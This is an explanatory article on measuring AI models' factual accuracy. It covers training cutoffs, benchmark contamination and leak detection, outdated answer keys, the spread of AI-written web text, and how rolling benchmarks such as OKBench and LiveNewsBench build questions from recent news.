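# Newly published primary sources as test material for the factual accuracy of AI models

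## Why do published factual tests stop working?

A factuality benchmark is a set of questions with recorded answers that researchers use to measure how often a language model gets facts right. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions from 2017, is a well-known example that researchers still use. Tests like it tend to become less reliable for two reasons. Developers train new models on text from the open web, which includes the published test, so a later model may score well because it has seen the questions. The recorded answers can also become outdated as facts change. One remedy is to keep writing new questions from material that has just been published, such as this week's reporting, a new court judgment or the latest official statistics. Whether this helps depends largely on how a model gets its facts.

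### How a model learns a fact, and when it stops

A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. When the training text includes a sentence about a new prime minister, for example, the training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make that sentence slightly more probable. After enough of these adjustments, the model can name the prime minister. A model's stored knowledge is what it can state from training alone, without documents or search.

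Models learn facts mainly through repetition in their training text. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers planted invented facts in the training text of small models and varied how often each one appeared. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these facts climbed quickly over the first 300 or so appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that how often a real fact occurs in the training text also strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which knowledge built up through many tiny updates that decayed unless the fact appeared again.

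A developer stops collecting text at some point, so a model's training data contains little or nothing written after a certain date, called the training cutoff. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the cutoff for its Claude Haiku 4.5 model. But people go on writing about an event for months or years after it happens, so the training data contains few mentions of events just before the cutoff and may give a model almost no information about them.

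*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 200 four-option questions on Chinese and US finance for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. It plots each model's accuracy by the month in which the facts became public. Haiku 4.5 got 37.0% right for January 2025 and 27.2% for February, where blind guessing gives 25%. Anthropic also gives February 2025 as the date for the model's "reliable" knowledge, five months before its training data ends. The match is partly luck, because the estimated date of the drop mostly fell anywhere between July 2024 and April 2025 when Li and colleagues resampled the questions.

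A model's reliable knowledge can end before or after the cutoff date its developer states. OpenAI states a cutoff of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but Li and colleagues found that the model's accuracy reached its floor only in June. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an older OpenAI model, ends nearly a year before its stated cutoff. Many developers don't state a cutoff at all. *JFinBench* (2026), a test of Japanese financial knowledge, lists the cutoff as "Not reported" for nine of twelve recent models.

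### How a question gets its mark

A tester can run a question in three settings. In the closed-book setting, the model gets only the question and must rely on stored knowledge. In the source-given setting, the tester also supplies the document containing the answer. In the search setting, the model may use the web. These settings measure different things, so readers can't properly interpret a score without knowing which one the tester used.

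A person or, more often, a program then compares the reply with the answer key, the answer that the test counts as correct. This is trivial for multiple choice, but for free text, test makers often ask a second language model whether the reply and the key state the same fact. Numbers need a tolerance. When Li and colleagues asked models to recall a company's earnings per share, they accepted anything within five cents or 10% of the real figure, whichever was larger.

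A model can also abstain, which means responding "I don't know" instead of answering. If a test gives no credit for abstaining and no penalty for errors, a model scores best by always guessing. Some models guess often however they are scored. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-OSS-120B declined 5.9% of questions before its measured boundary and only 32.2% after it, so it still answered most questions about a period it had little information about.

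An answer key is meant to record the ground truth, the actual state of the world. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, asks for the most populated country in the world, and its key says China. The answer is now India, so a model that correctly replies "India" loses a point. This is a key error, a disagreement between the answer key and the ground truth. Some key errors are there from the start, and others arise when the correct answer changes. *How often do Answers Change?* (2026) notes that early question sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions treated all answers as permanent.

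A model's wrong answer may also be one that used to be correct. For example, a model asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026 might name Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique, the current one. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) separates outdated answers like this from invented ones, where the name doesn't match anyone who has held the post. Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring marks both as wrong without distinguishing them.

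The best basis for a test's answer key is usually a primary source, the first record of a fact by someone who witnessed, measured, decided or directly investigated it. Examples include a reporter's account of a council vote she watched, the judgment in which a court sets damages, and a weather station's log of the noon temperature. An encyclopedia article that cites these sources can add errors of its own.

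### Three routes into the training data

Contamination, in the broad sense, means that a test's questions, answers or source facts are in a model's training data, which raises the model's score. This happens in such different ways that using one word for all of them causes confusion.

In the simplest case, a model's training data contains the exact test question with its answer. This still happens in careful projects. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. In one of its later-stage training sets, they found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has since fixed the mistake.

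A test can also leak as a paraphrase or a translation. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training data contained reworded versions of all the problems in MBPP, a programming test, and 76% of those in another, CodeForces. Developers filter their data against known tests, but the filters mostly look for matching text, and no single standard method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. When the researchers trained models on reworded items at roughly the natural rate of such duplicates, about 4 in 10,000, accuracy on unseen questions from the same reasoning test rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. That figure comes from reasoning puzzles, and the effect on factual questions may differ.

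In the remaining case, the model has encountered the fact in a source such as a newspaper article or a court database, and the tester happened to write a question about it, without the test ever leaking. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) separates this case from leaks by asking whether keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a copied or reworded question, but not to the source document. This rule is particularly useful for factual tests, because a reworded quiz question and an ordinary sentence that states the answer can look almost the same.

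Angulo and colleagues add that prior access is contamination only when the model reaches its score by some route other than the ability the tester claims to measure, not "in itself". If the tester claims to measure stored knowledge, recalling a fact the model has read is the ability being tested. A pupil who learned the capital of Australia from an atlas has not cheated in a geography exam, but one who saw the exam paper beforehand has. If the tester claims to measure forecasting, prior access is contamination, because a model that has read about the outcome is not predicting it. So the first two routes are leaks, and the third is ordinary learning unless the tester claims to measure more than recall.

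### Why outsiders can rarely prove a leak

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists the rules that developers have used. For instance, OpenAI looked for sequences that appeared in both the test and the training data, using a length of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This method requires access to the training data and, as the Olmo results show, misses reworded test questions.

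Without the training data, an auditor can look at the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which should be higher for passages it was trained on. This signal is very weak for single passages, since developers train on huge collections and usually use each text about once. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters in which such methods performed barely above chance. It also describes how an audit can misleadingly seem to succeed. If the auditor compares old texts, which may have been in the training data, with new ones, which cannot have been, a classifier can separate the two groups from the texts alone, without using the model.

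Pooling many questions helps, and Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out by how much. Let α be the share of a test's questions that the model saw in training, *m* the number of questions that the auditor tries, and ρ a measure of how differently the model behaves on questions that it has seen. What an audit can detect depends on the product α·ρ·√*m*. Because of the square root, a leak half as large takes four times as many questions to find. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate, their approximation is

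*m* ≈ (2.486 / (α·*e*))²

where *e* is the average gap between seen and unseen questions on the auditor's chosen score, in standard deviations. With a gap of half a standard deviation and a tenth of the test leaked, that comes to about 2,500 questions. TruthfulQA, a popular factual test, has 817. The formula is only a rough guide (it failed in all nine settings where the researchers tried the small sample sizes that it recommended), but it does explain why "no evidence of contamination" may only mean that the audit was too weak to find any.

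Methods for detecting whether a model has trained on a test also appear unreliable in practice. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, ran three leading methods on 25 models and got the correct verdict in 201 of 335 cases, or 60%. One method wrongly indicated that the open model OLMo 2 had trained on parts of two tests that its developers had kept out of the training data. This probably happened because those parts differed in style from the comparison questions.

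The last approach compares scores on questions from before and after the cutoff. A sudden drop is suspicious in mathematics or programming, where skill should not depend on the date of the problem, but it is expected for facts. In *FinCutBench*, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 points between the first and last four months of a 13-month window. Four older models that predate the whole window fell by only 3.9 points on the same questions, so the later questions were hardly more difficult. The drop is good evidence of where Astra's knowledge ends, but it can't show whether the test leaked, because accuracy would fall the same way whether the model had seen the test or only read the news.

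An outsider testing a closed model usually has no training data to search and no confirmed case to calibrate against. Angulo and colleagues think the honest entry for direct leaks is often "unknown", and Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistics cannot replace openness about where the data came from. That seems right, and it is a strong reason to prefer tests that could not have leaked over tests that someone has to clear of leaks afterwards.

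### What age does to the answer key

Even a test that never leaked would go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five factuality benchmarks (TriviaQA, BoolQ, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA and SelfAware) and eight models released between July 2023 and September 2024. They picked out the time-sensitive questions, those with a checkable answer that can change. In July 2025 they ran an automated web search for the current answer to each, then compared the benchmark's answer, the current answer and the model's reply.

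The paper reports three metrics, all as shares of the time-sensitive questions. The *dataset drift score* is the share of questions where the answer key disagrees with the current answer. The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share where a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the key differs. The *temporal alignment gap* is the model's accuracy against current answers minus its accuracy against the key, so a positive gap means the model's answers are more up to date than the key.

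The drift scores are 37% for TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and 28% for SelfAware. Jiang and colleagues also give 63.78% for BoolQ and 24.19% for Natural Questions, but these two look like copying errors because they are identical to the accuracy of one of the models, Qwen2.5-14B, on the same tests. The BoolQ figure cannot be right in any case. GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer on 77.78% of the questions and the key on 73.33%, so the current answer and the key must agree on at least 51% of them, and the drift can be at most 49%. Without the BoolQ figure, there is little sign that older tests have drifted more, since TriviaQA is five years older than TruthfulQA and has the same score. Some of the drift will also come from failed searches, since three reviewers who checked a sample of 105 "current" answers judged 89.52% of them to be accurate.

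The effect on scores is real and smaller than these percentages suggest. The misleading rate runs from about 8% to 24% depending on the model and the test, but time-sensitive questions make up only 2% of TriviaQA and 20% of TruthfulQA, with the others in between. Multiplying the two gives the points that a model loses on the whole test:

| Test | Time-sensitive share | GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate | Points lost on the whole test |
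|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.22% | 19.92% | 0.4 |
| BoolQ | 13.76% | 17.11% | 2.4 |
| Natural Questions | 10.19% | 24.06% | 2.5 |
| SelfAware | 11.15% | 22.10% | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 19.58% | 23.13% | 4.5 |

The 4.5 points on TruthfulQA are the largest loss for any of the eight models, but even a few points can reorder a leaderboard, and the error varies between models. On TruthfulQA's time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o-mini beats Llama-3-8B by only 3 points under the original answer key and by 26 under current answers, because the original key gives credit for outdated answers. About 70% of the alignment gaps are positive, and models with later cutoffs would presumably lose more.

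Supplying a document does not necessarily help. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, and when the researchers included it, GPT-4o-mini's gap fell from +4.44 to −14.89. The model had stored the newer fact but answered from the outdated passage.

### What testers have tried

Cheng and colleagues survey the responses, as does *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Some testers keep the questions or answers private, encrypt them, or add a "canary string", a unique marker that lets willing developers find the test in their data and remove it. Secrecy can block copies and paraphrases, but it stops outsiders from checking the answer key, which still goes out of date. Others rephrase old questions or change their details, which works better for arithmetic than for facts, because a reworded question about the most populated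 country still has the same answer. A third group uses rolling benchmarks, such as LiveBench, which regularly replace their questions with newer ones (FreshQA, by contrast, keeps much the same questions and updates the answers). Of the three responses, only rolling benchmarks deal with both leaks and stale keys, at least in principle. But a question about a new event may be inferable, meaning that a model can work out or guess the answer from what it already knew, and a key written within days of the event is only as reliable as its source. Can a continuing supply of questions from newly published primary sources measure the factual accuracy of AI models better than fixed tests do, at a price someone would pay?

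## How does machine-written text weaken the sources for factual tests?

A test built on newly published sources works only if those sources record something a person saw, read or measured, but language models write a growing share of new text. AI rewrites of a test's questions and answers can enter training data in forms that developers' filters miss. When a test uses AI-written articles as sources, a model's own mistake can end up in the answer key.

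### How much new text do models write?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use as training data. Their paper, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimates that 24% of pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text that a model had written or edited. Many pages in the archive are older than ChatGPT, so the share among new pages is higher. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates a share of roughly 35% for websites published in the first half of 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the Pew Research Center, also reports 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The highest figure is from the marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*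 reports that models write most of the text in about half of new English-language articles, a share that has changed little since early 2025.

American newspapers use AI less. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Maryland, found signs of AI writing in 9.1% of articles from summer 2025 (5.2% wholly AI-generated and 3.9% mixed). The share was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It may have grown since. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 1,000 news articles from November 2026, and it labelled 812 of them human. However, they had gathered the articles to compare detectors, not to estimate a national share. In Turkey, *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) classed only 2%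 to 3% of January 2026 items from three outlets as rewritten or revised by a model.

All these figures depend on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a text. The table gives the sample and the known error rates for the main estimates. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector flags as AI, and a miss is an AI-written text that it fails to flag.

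| Study | Sample | What counted | Share | Detector and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages, all languages, 2019 to August 2026 | Any AI-written or AI-edited text | 24% of all pages | Open Pangram and Binoculars; the estimate corrects for false positives and misses |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 English pages, 2021 to July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | 10% of all pages, 35% of those dated after ChatGPT | Open Pangram; about 1% false positives, not corrected |
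| Dolezal and colleagues | Monthly samples of new English websites, August 2022 to May 2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted text | About 35% of new sites | Pangram 3; no errors on texts over 50 words in the team's own small tests |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, 2020 to March 2026 | Mostly AI-written articles | 50% of new articles | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; 1.4–1.8% false positives, 0.1–2.0% misses |
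| Russell and colleagues | 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers, June to September 2025 | Wholly or partly AI-written articles | 9.1% | Pangram 2; 0.001% false positives by the company's count, 0.08% by an outside one |

The five estimates are not fully independent, because all of them use some version of Pangram. Pangram employees also co-wrote the newspaper study. Russell and colleagues did compare Pangram's labels with those of a rival, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98% of the articles that Pangram labeled human but only 78% of those it labeled AI-generated.

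Even studies with the same detector can disagree. For English pages in the summer of 2026, Bestvater and colleagues report 10%, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages in English only. Misses explain little of this. If a detector flags a share *f* of pages, with a false-positive rate *p* and a detection rate *d*, the true share is about

(*f* − *p*) / (*d* − *p*)

Visokay and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 73% on fully AI-written English text. Correcting Pew's 10% for that rate and for 1% false positives raises it to 13%. The rest of the gap must come from other choices, such as the score at which the team flags a page and which pages it leaves out. So the AI-written share of English pages could be from a tenth to a third.

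Both teams find much less AI text on government and university sites. Pew reports about 1% on .gov and .edu domains, compared with roughly 10% on .com, and Visokay and colleagues report about 6%, compared with 30%. This helps testers because many official statistics and court records are on government sites.

### Paraphrases that filters miss

Suppose a test includes a question about how much a court ordered a shipping company to pay, and someone posts the question and answer online. A site that uses a model to rewrite other people's posts then reports that judges told the shipper to hand over $4.2 million. The rewrite gives away the answer but shares no long run of words with the original, so a filter for matching text doesn't catch it.

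People could always reword a question by hand, but it takes almost no effort with a model. These surveys show that a lot of AI-written text reaches the archive from which developers draw training data, but they did not measure how much of that text carries test content, such as reworded questions.

Rewrites also spread the underlying facts, so an obscure fact may not stay obscure for long. A model may not learn a fact from a single local report, but it could learn it from hundreds of rewrites of that report.

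Both effects take time, because a rewrite only affects models that later train on it. A tester who uses a question within weeks of the event and then retires it avoids most of this harm. A wrong answer key, however, distorts the results from the first day.

### From a model's mistake to the answer key

A small case from 2023 shows how a model's false output can come to look like a reference fact. ChatGPT had generated the claim that no African country's name begins with K, and that Kenya comes closest. Emergent Mind, a website about AI, published the text, and Google's search engine then displayed it as the highlighted answer when people searched for African countries beginning with K.

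Such an error could end up in a test's answer key. Jiang and colleagues used automated web searches to find current answers when they audited old benchmarks. If a tester's search had returned Google's highlighted answer, the key would have been "none", and a model would have lost a point for answering "Kenya" and gained one for repeating ChatGPT's mistake. This scenario is hypothetical, and a tester would probably have noticed the error because anyone can check how Kenya is spelled. The date of a council vote in a small town is much harder to check.

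Newspapers do publish errors of that harder kind. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one invented claim in 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated and 5% of those labelled human. Typical examples were fabricated quotes, wrong statistics and misdated events, the same kinds of details that factual tests cover. The study did not track whether any of these claims reached later articles or tests.

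Discarding every flagged article would still leave articles with invented claims. If these rates hold for the whole newspaper sample, wholly AI-generated articles with an invented claim make up about 2% of all articles (41% of 5.2%). Articles labelled human that contain an invented claim make up about 4.5% (5% of 91%), because so many more articles are labelled human. These figures are rough because each rate comes from only 100 articles.

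A reporter's error usually lowers every accurate model's score equally, but a model's error can also raise the score of the model that made it. If 20 of the 1,000 answers in a test's key contain a model's mistakes, a perfect model scores 98%, while a model that makes exactly those 20 mistakes scores 100%. The tested model might share the mistakes because it is closely related to the one that wrote the articles and tends to fill gaps with the same plausible details. It might also find the articles through web search, or have trained on them.

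Dolezal and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that AI text is making the web less accurate, but their sample was too small to rule out a real increase in false claims. They had 50 people check factual claims from their sampled websites, and months with more AI text did not have significantly more false claims (correlation −0.19, *p* = 0.27). Each person checked claims from only five pages, so the study covered at most 250 pages over 33 months, or fewer than eight a month on average. The newspaper study compared AI-labelled and human-labelled articles directly and found a difference far too large to be chance.

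### What a primary source adds

A model's mistake can circulate like this only while nobody checks it against what happened. A thermometer reading depends on the temperature, a court judgment sets the damages, and a news report of a council vote comes from a reporter who heard it. If events had gone differently, these records would be different too, whereas a model that invents the result of a vote would write the same thing whichever way the vote went. A tester who can trace an answer back to such a record can therefore catch the mistake.

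A human byline does not guarantee that a person wrote the article. Russell and colleagues found one outlet, *Argonaut*, that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. They also tracked ten experienced reporters already known to use AI, and found that the flagged share of their work rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles disclosed any AI use, so readers would rarely know. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, credits the detector with exposing AI use at large papers too, including *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

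Reporters' use of AI complicates this, since a reporter can witness an event and still rely on a model to write it up. When a recording is transcribed, the recording is the primary source and the transcript is only a copy. Speech-recognition software can get a name or number wrong, or insert words nobody spoke, so a tester should listen to the few seconds of the recording that contain the answer.

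Translation poses a similar problem. The answer should come from the document in its original language, because a translation may get a figure or job title wrong even when the reporter did everything else properly. AI detectors are little help. When Russell and colleagues had a model translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, AI-likelihood scores fell by 13% on average, and translation was far more likely to hide AI writing than to make human writing look machine-written.

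The hardest case is when a model drafts an article from the notes of a reporter who watched the vote. The article's vote count is still sound if it matches the notes, but the model may have added a detail that wasn't in them. A tester should take the answer from the notes or the official minutes, and use the article only to find those sources.

An article written by a person may still quote AI-generated text. Russell and colleagues describe a *Calexico Chronicle* story about a school grant. Pangram labelled the story human-written, but it contained an apparently AI-generated quote, probably sent to the reporter. Pangram also reports AI text in 48% of releases on the distribution service PR Newswire in June 2026, about double the share a year earlier (Aerts, 2026, *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*). However it was drafted, a press release is still a primary source for what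 a company announced, but not for whether the announcement is true.

### What detectors and provenance records can establish

The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI text. In tests by Desai and colleagues on 9,687 human-written English documents, Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model prompted to classify them, flagged one. Free tools can do much worse on ordinary web pages. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on pages archived before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, and it flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

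Detectors also struggle when a reporter drafts with AI. Desai and colleagues asked separately who wrote a text's prose and who supplied its ideas (its claims, events and organisation). When a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose, the best system they tested, Claude Fable 5.2, recognised the AI prose 81% of the time and correctly credited the ideas to a person 99% of the time. Knowing who supplied the ideas is closer to what a tester needs, but it doesn't show that a text is accurate, because people can also choose to write something false.

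AI-text detectors can't check the answer to a test question, which is often just a name, a date or a number. Dolezal and colleagues found that Binoculars, a free detector, wrongly flagged 35% of human texts of ten words or fewer. Even a perfect detector would show only whether a person or a machine wrote a text, not whether it is accurate. In the newspaper study's hand check, 59 of the 100 AI-labelled articles contained no invented claims, while 5 of the human-labelled articles contained at least one. A flag is a good reason to look for the underlying record, which is still worth checking when a source isn't flagged.

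Provenance records offer another approach by documenting where a file came from. Dolezal and colleagues suggest standards like C2PA, under which a camera or publisher attaches a cryptographically signed history to a file. The signature can show who signed the file and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the contents are true or whether a person who typed a paragraph copied it from a chatbot. A missing record also proves little, because people can strip it from a file and many publishers never add one.

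A dated archive copy is a simpler record and often more useful, because the date printed on a page may not be the date of its text. Graphite found that Pangram flagged 1.8% of articles dated before ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues found that a recent version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages (about 0.01%) that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. One likely reason for the difference is that Graphite took its articles from a 2026 crawl, by which time publishers could have rewritten some of them under the original date. Russell and colleagues found a reporter who appeared to have done this. A tester who saves a copy of each source on the day of publication can later show what it contained then and whether it has changed since.

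## How is a test built from this week's news?

To turn an article into a test question, someone has to pick a fact from it, word a question that a stranger could understand, record the answer and check it. The first rolling benchmark built on news used ready-made questions from news websites. Newer benchmarks use questions written by language models, which allows much larger tests but also introduces errors that a quiz writer would probably catch.

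### Early designs

The weekly test *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) began in June 2022. The researchers used a script to copy the weekly news quizzes from CNN, USA Today and the British magazine *The Week*, each of which has about ten multiple-choice questions. At 3 a.m. GMT every Saturday, they posted the 30 or so questions with search results that a model could use as evidence. Anyone could submit a model's answers until the next set came out.

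About 12% of the questions could be answered without recent news. When Microsoft retired its Internet Explorer browser, for example, a quiz asked what year it had first appeared. Kasai and colleagues kept such questions because real users ask them too, but a tester who wants only new facts would have to remove them. The researchers also answered 300 questions themselves using Google and got 96.7% right, so they disagreed with the answer key on about ten, some of which may have been errors in the key.

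A weekly test also needs someone to run it every week. The RealTime QA dataset that *NeoQA* (2025) used ends on January 12, 2024, so *NeoQA* had to collect another 660 newer questions from the same quizzes through the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages.

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) describes FreshQA, a test that keeps the same questions and updates their answers. Researchers and freelancers wrote its 600 questions, split evenly between four types. The answers to the first three types almost never change, change over several years, or change within a year. The fourth type has a false premise that the model must point out, such as a question about which round Novak Djokovic lost in at the 2022 Australian Open, when officials didn't let him play. The team left out questions whose answers change more than once a week, and recorded when to next review each remaining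 answer.

This keeps the answer keys current as long as people keep up with the reviews. It doesn't prevent leaks, because the questions are public and don't change. Many of the answers don't change either, and *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer 74% of the questions without web access.

A newer design automates the updates. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) pairs each question with a small program instead of a stored answer. If the question is about "tomorrow", the program works out the date, opens the source's web page and reads the value. Running it on October 31 and again on November 1 gives two different answers, each correct for its day. But if the website changes its layout, the program could fail or read the wrong number, so someone still has to maintain it.

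White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) describe *LiveBench*, a test of about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. They aim to replace a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so that the whole test is replaced in about six months. They hold back each month's new questions for a month. Since most questions carry over from one update to the next, a model's scores before and after an update should be roughly comparable.

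In LiveBench, a model has to summarise, simplify or paraphrase a recent article from *The Guardian*, or write a story about it, while obeying instructions such as a word limit. The score depends only on whether the model follows those instructions, not on whether it gets the article's facts right, so a summary that got every name wrong could still earn full marks.

### OKBench: questions from one day of articles

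*OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) builds tests without any human involvement. Its program can produce a new test on any day, and the set from March 22, 2025 has 2,350 questions.

The program collects articles from the past 24 hours through the RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles) of 29 outlets, including Reuters, *PC Gamer* and *Vanity Fair*. The OpenAI model GPT-4.1 then writes five multiple-choice questions about each article. The prompt requires facts that a reader could get only from the article and a correct option copied word for word from it. The three wrong options must be the same kind of thing as the correct one, such as all dates or all hospitals, and at least one should closely resemble it. Questions about a continuing situation must include "as of" and a date, so that the answer doesn't go out of date.

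GPT-4.1 then checks each question under a second prompt. A question passes if it doesn't refer to "the article", gives clear dates, names the people and organisations involved, and makes clear which event it is about. The prompt includes the question but not the article, so GPT-4.1 can't check the answer against its source at this step. The criteria also don't cover whether the fact is new. Li and colleagues give 2,350 as both the number of questions GPT-4.1 wrote and the number in the finished set, so it is unclear how many questions fail.

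Finally, the program gives the set a signature that records the model version, its settings, the time and a random identifier. Two people who run the program on the same day get different questions, so anyone who reports a score needs to cite the signature and share the exact set.

To check the quality of the questions, Li and colleagues recruited two panels of four computer science PhD students. The first panel assessed 200 questions and judged 92% of them clear, but only 66% were both clear and had a new answer. One question that failed asked when the boxer George Foreman was born.

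The 66% is rough because the students applied the freshness rule very differently. One rejected 4 of 60 questions as old and another rejected 26 of 60, though they mostly judged different questions. Two students judged each of 40 questions, and they agreed only twice that a question was old and never that one was ambiguous. Li and colleagues therefore treat clarity as their main measure of quality. That seems too lenient for a test of new facts, since a model may be able to answer old questions from stored knowledge. One of the sample questions they present as typical output is about the year Pope Francis had part of a lung removed (1957).

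The second panel checked 100 answers. Each student guessed first, then read the article and answered again, then saw the answer key and judged whether the article exactly supported it. After reading, the students chose the key's answer all 100 times. They judged it exactly supported in 88 cases. The other 12 all came from one student, who later attributed them to confusion about a date. This is a good result, but finding no mismatches in 100 answers is compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 3%, or 70 questions in a set of 2,350.

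Neither panel checked whether the article was true. If a reporter names the wrong hospital, GPT-4.1 copies the wrong name into the answer key, and a student who reads the article will agree with the key. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their program could spread false or retracted reports in this way.

### LiveNewsBench: several articles for each event

Zhang and colleagues built LiveNewsBench to test how well models search the web, so they wanted harder questions that combine facts from several articles. They start from Wikipedia's archive of current events, which lists major world news day by day with a short summary of each event. The process then runs as follows:

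1. GPT-4.1 turns the summary into a search query. A search engine looks for articles from about 100 permitted outlets, dated from 3 days before the event to 11 days after it. The program adds any news articles that Wikipedia cites.
2. The program downloads archived copies, and GPT-4.1 removes articles about other events. This leaves an average of 5.3 articles per event.
3. GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, reads the articles, proposes several questions and picks the best, quoting the sentences that support its answer. If the articles don't support a good question, it should skip the event.
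4. GPT-5.1 answers the question again from the articles, this time without seeing the first answer. The program drops the question if the two answers differ.
5. GPT-5.1 compares the question with a reworded version of the drafting rules, and the program drops any question that breaks one.
6. One of the researchers accepts or rejects each remaining question, without editing it, until 200 have passed.

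The drafting rules require a question that makes sense on its own and a short answer that is unlikely to change. The prompt also gives examples of bad questions. One states how much the football club Chelsea earned for winning a final and from the whole tournament, then asks for the difference, so a model could answer by subtraction without looking anything up.

The test set in the first release has 340 questions about events in November and December 2025, including the 200 that the researcher approved. The researcher rejected about 15% of the questions that had passed every automatic check. An outside researcher who reviewed 100 questions rejected 19% and agreed with the first researcher 92% of the time. If the 15% rate holds for the full set, about 50 of the 340 questions break at least one rule. Models got similar scores on the full set and on the approved questions, so these faults may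 have little effect on rankings.

The re-answering step catches slips, but not a misreading that GPT-5.1 makes both times. Zhang and colleagues decided against using a different model because models that are worse at reading would have thrown out difficult questions along with faulty ones. The human reviewer compares each question with its source and could catch some of these misreadings.

As with OKBench, nobody checks whether the articles are right. Using five articles gives limited protection against errors, partly because several may repeat the same news agency report. Under the drafting prompt, GPT-5.1 must also combine different facts from different articles in each question, and using one article to confirm another isn't enough. An error in any of those facts can therefore make the answer wrong. If each fact independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, a question that combined three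 would have about a 6% chance of resting on an error (1 − 0.98³).

The choice of outlets matters for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues describe their list as reputable outlets from a range of regions and political positions. It includes Reuters and the BBC, but also RT and Sputnik, which the Russian state controls. The program gives all the outlets equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues argue that few of the questions can be faulty, because the best search system agreed with the answer key 90% of the time. This suggests that most questions have an answer a searcher can find. But it is weak evidence that the articles behind the key are accurate, because a system that finds the same mistaken articles will give the same mistaken answer.

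### Starting from fact-checks or a database

*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) takes its answers from the verdicts of professional fact-checkers rather than from news reports. A model receives a claim, often with a picture or video, and has to judge whether it is acceptable as presented. The researchers add 1,000 claims for each quarter, and by early 2026 they had 25,000 in 54 languages.

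Fact-checkers often publish their articles with a standard data record, called ClaimReview, that gives the claim and the verdict. Rothermel and colleagues collected about 398,000 of these records and kept those from organisations that belong to one of two professional networks. Language models then extract the text of each fact-check, look for the post where the claim appeared, and rewrite the claim so that it makes sense on its own. Four models convert verdicts such as "half true" or "three Pinocchios" into scores from −1 to +1. They score whether any picture or video appears in its proper context, whether the statement is true, and whether it leaves out something important. The worst of these scores determines the overall score, and the program drops claims on which the models disagree too much.

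This source contains very few true claims, because fact-checkers mostly write about false or misleading ones. Only about 0.3% of the records yield a claim that is acceptable as it stands, so a model could do very well on such a test by calling everything false. The researchers therefore have models correct the false claims, using the fact-checker's explanation. For example, if a post says that a photograph shows this week's flood and the fact-checker finds that it dates from 2019, the corrected claim gives the date as 2019. The researchers then use other prompts to remove corrections that nobody would plausibly share, which make up 23% of the total, and have the four models score the rest again.

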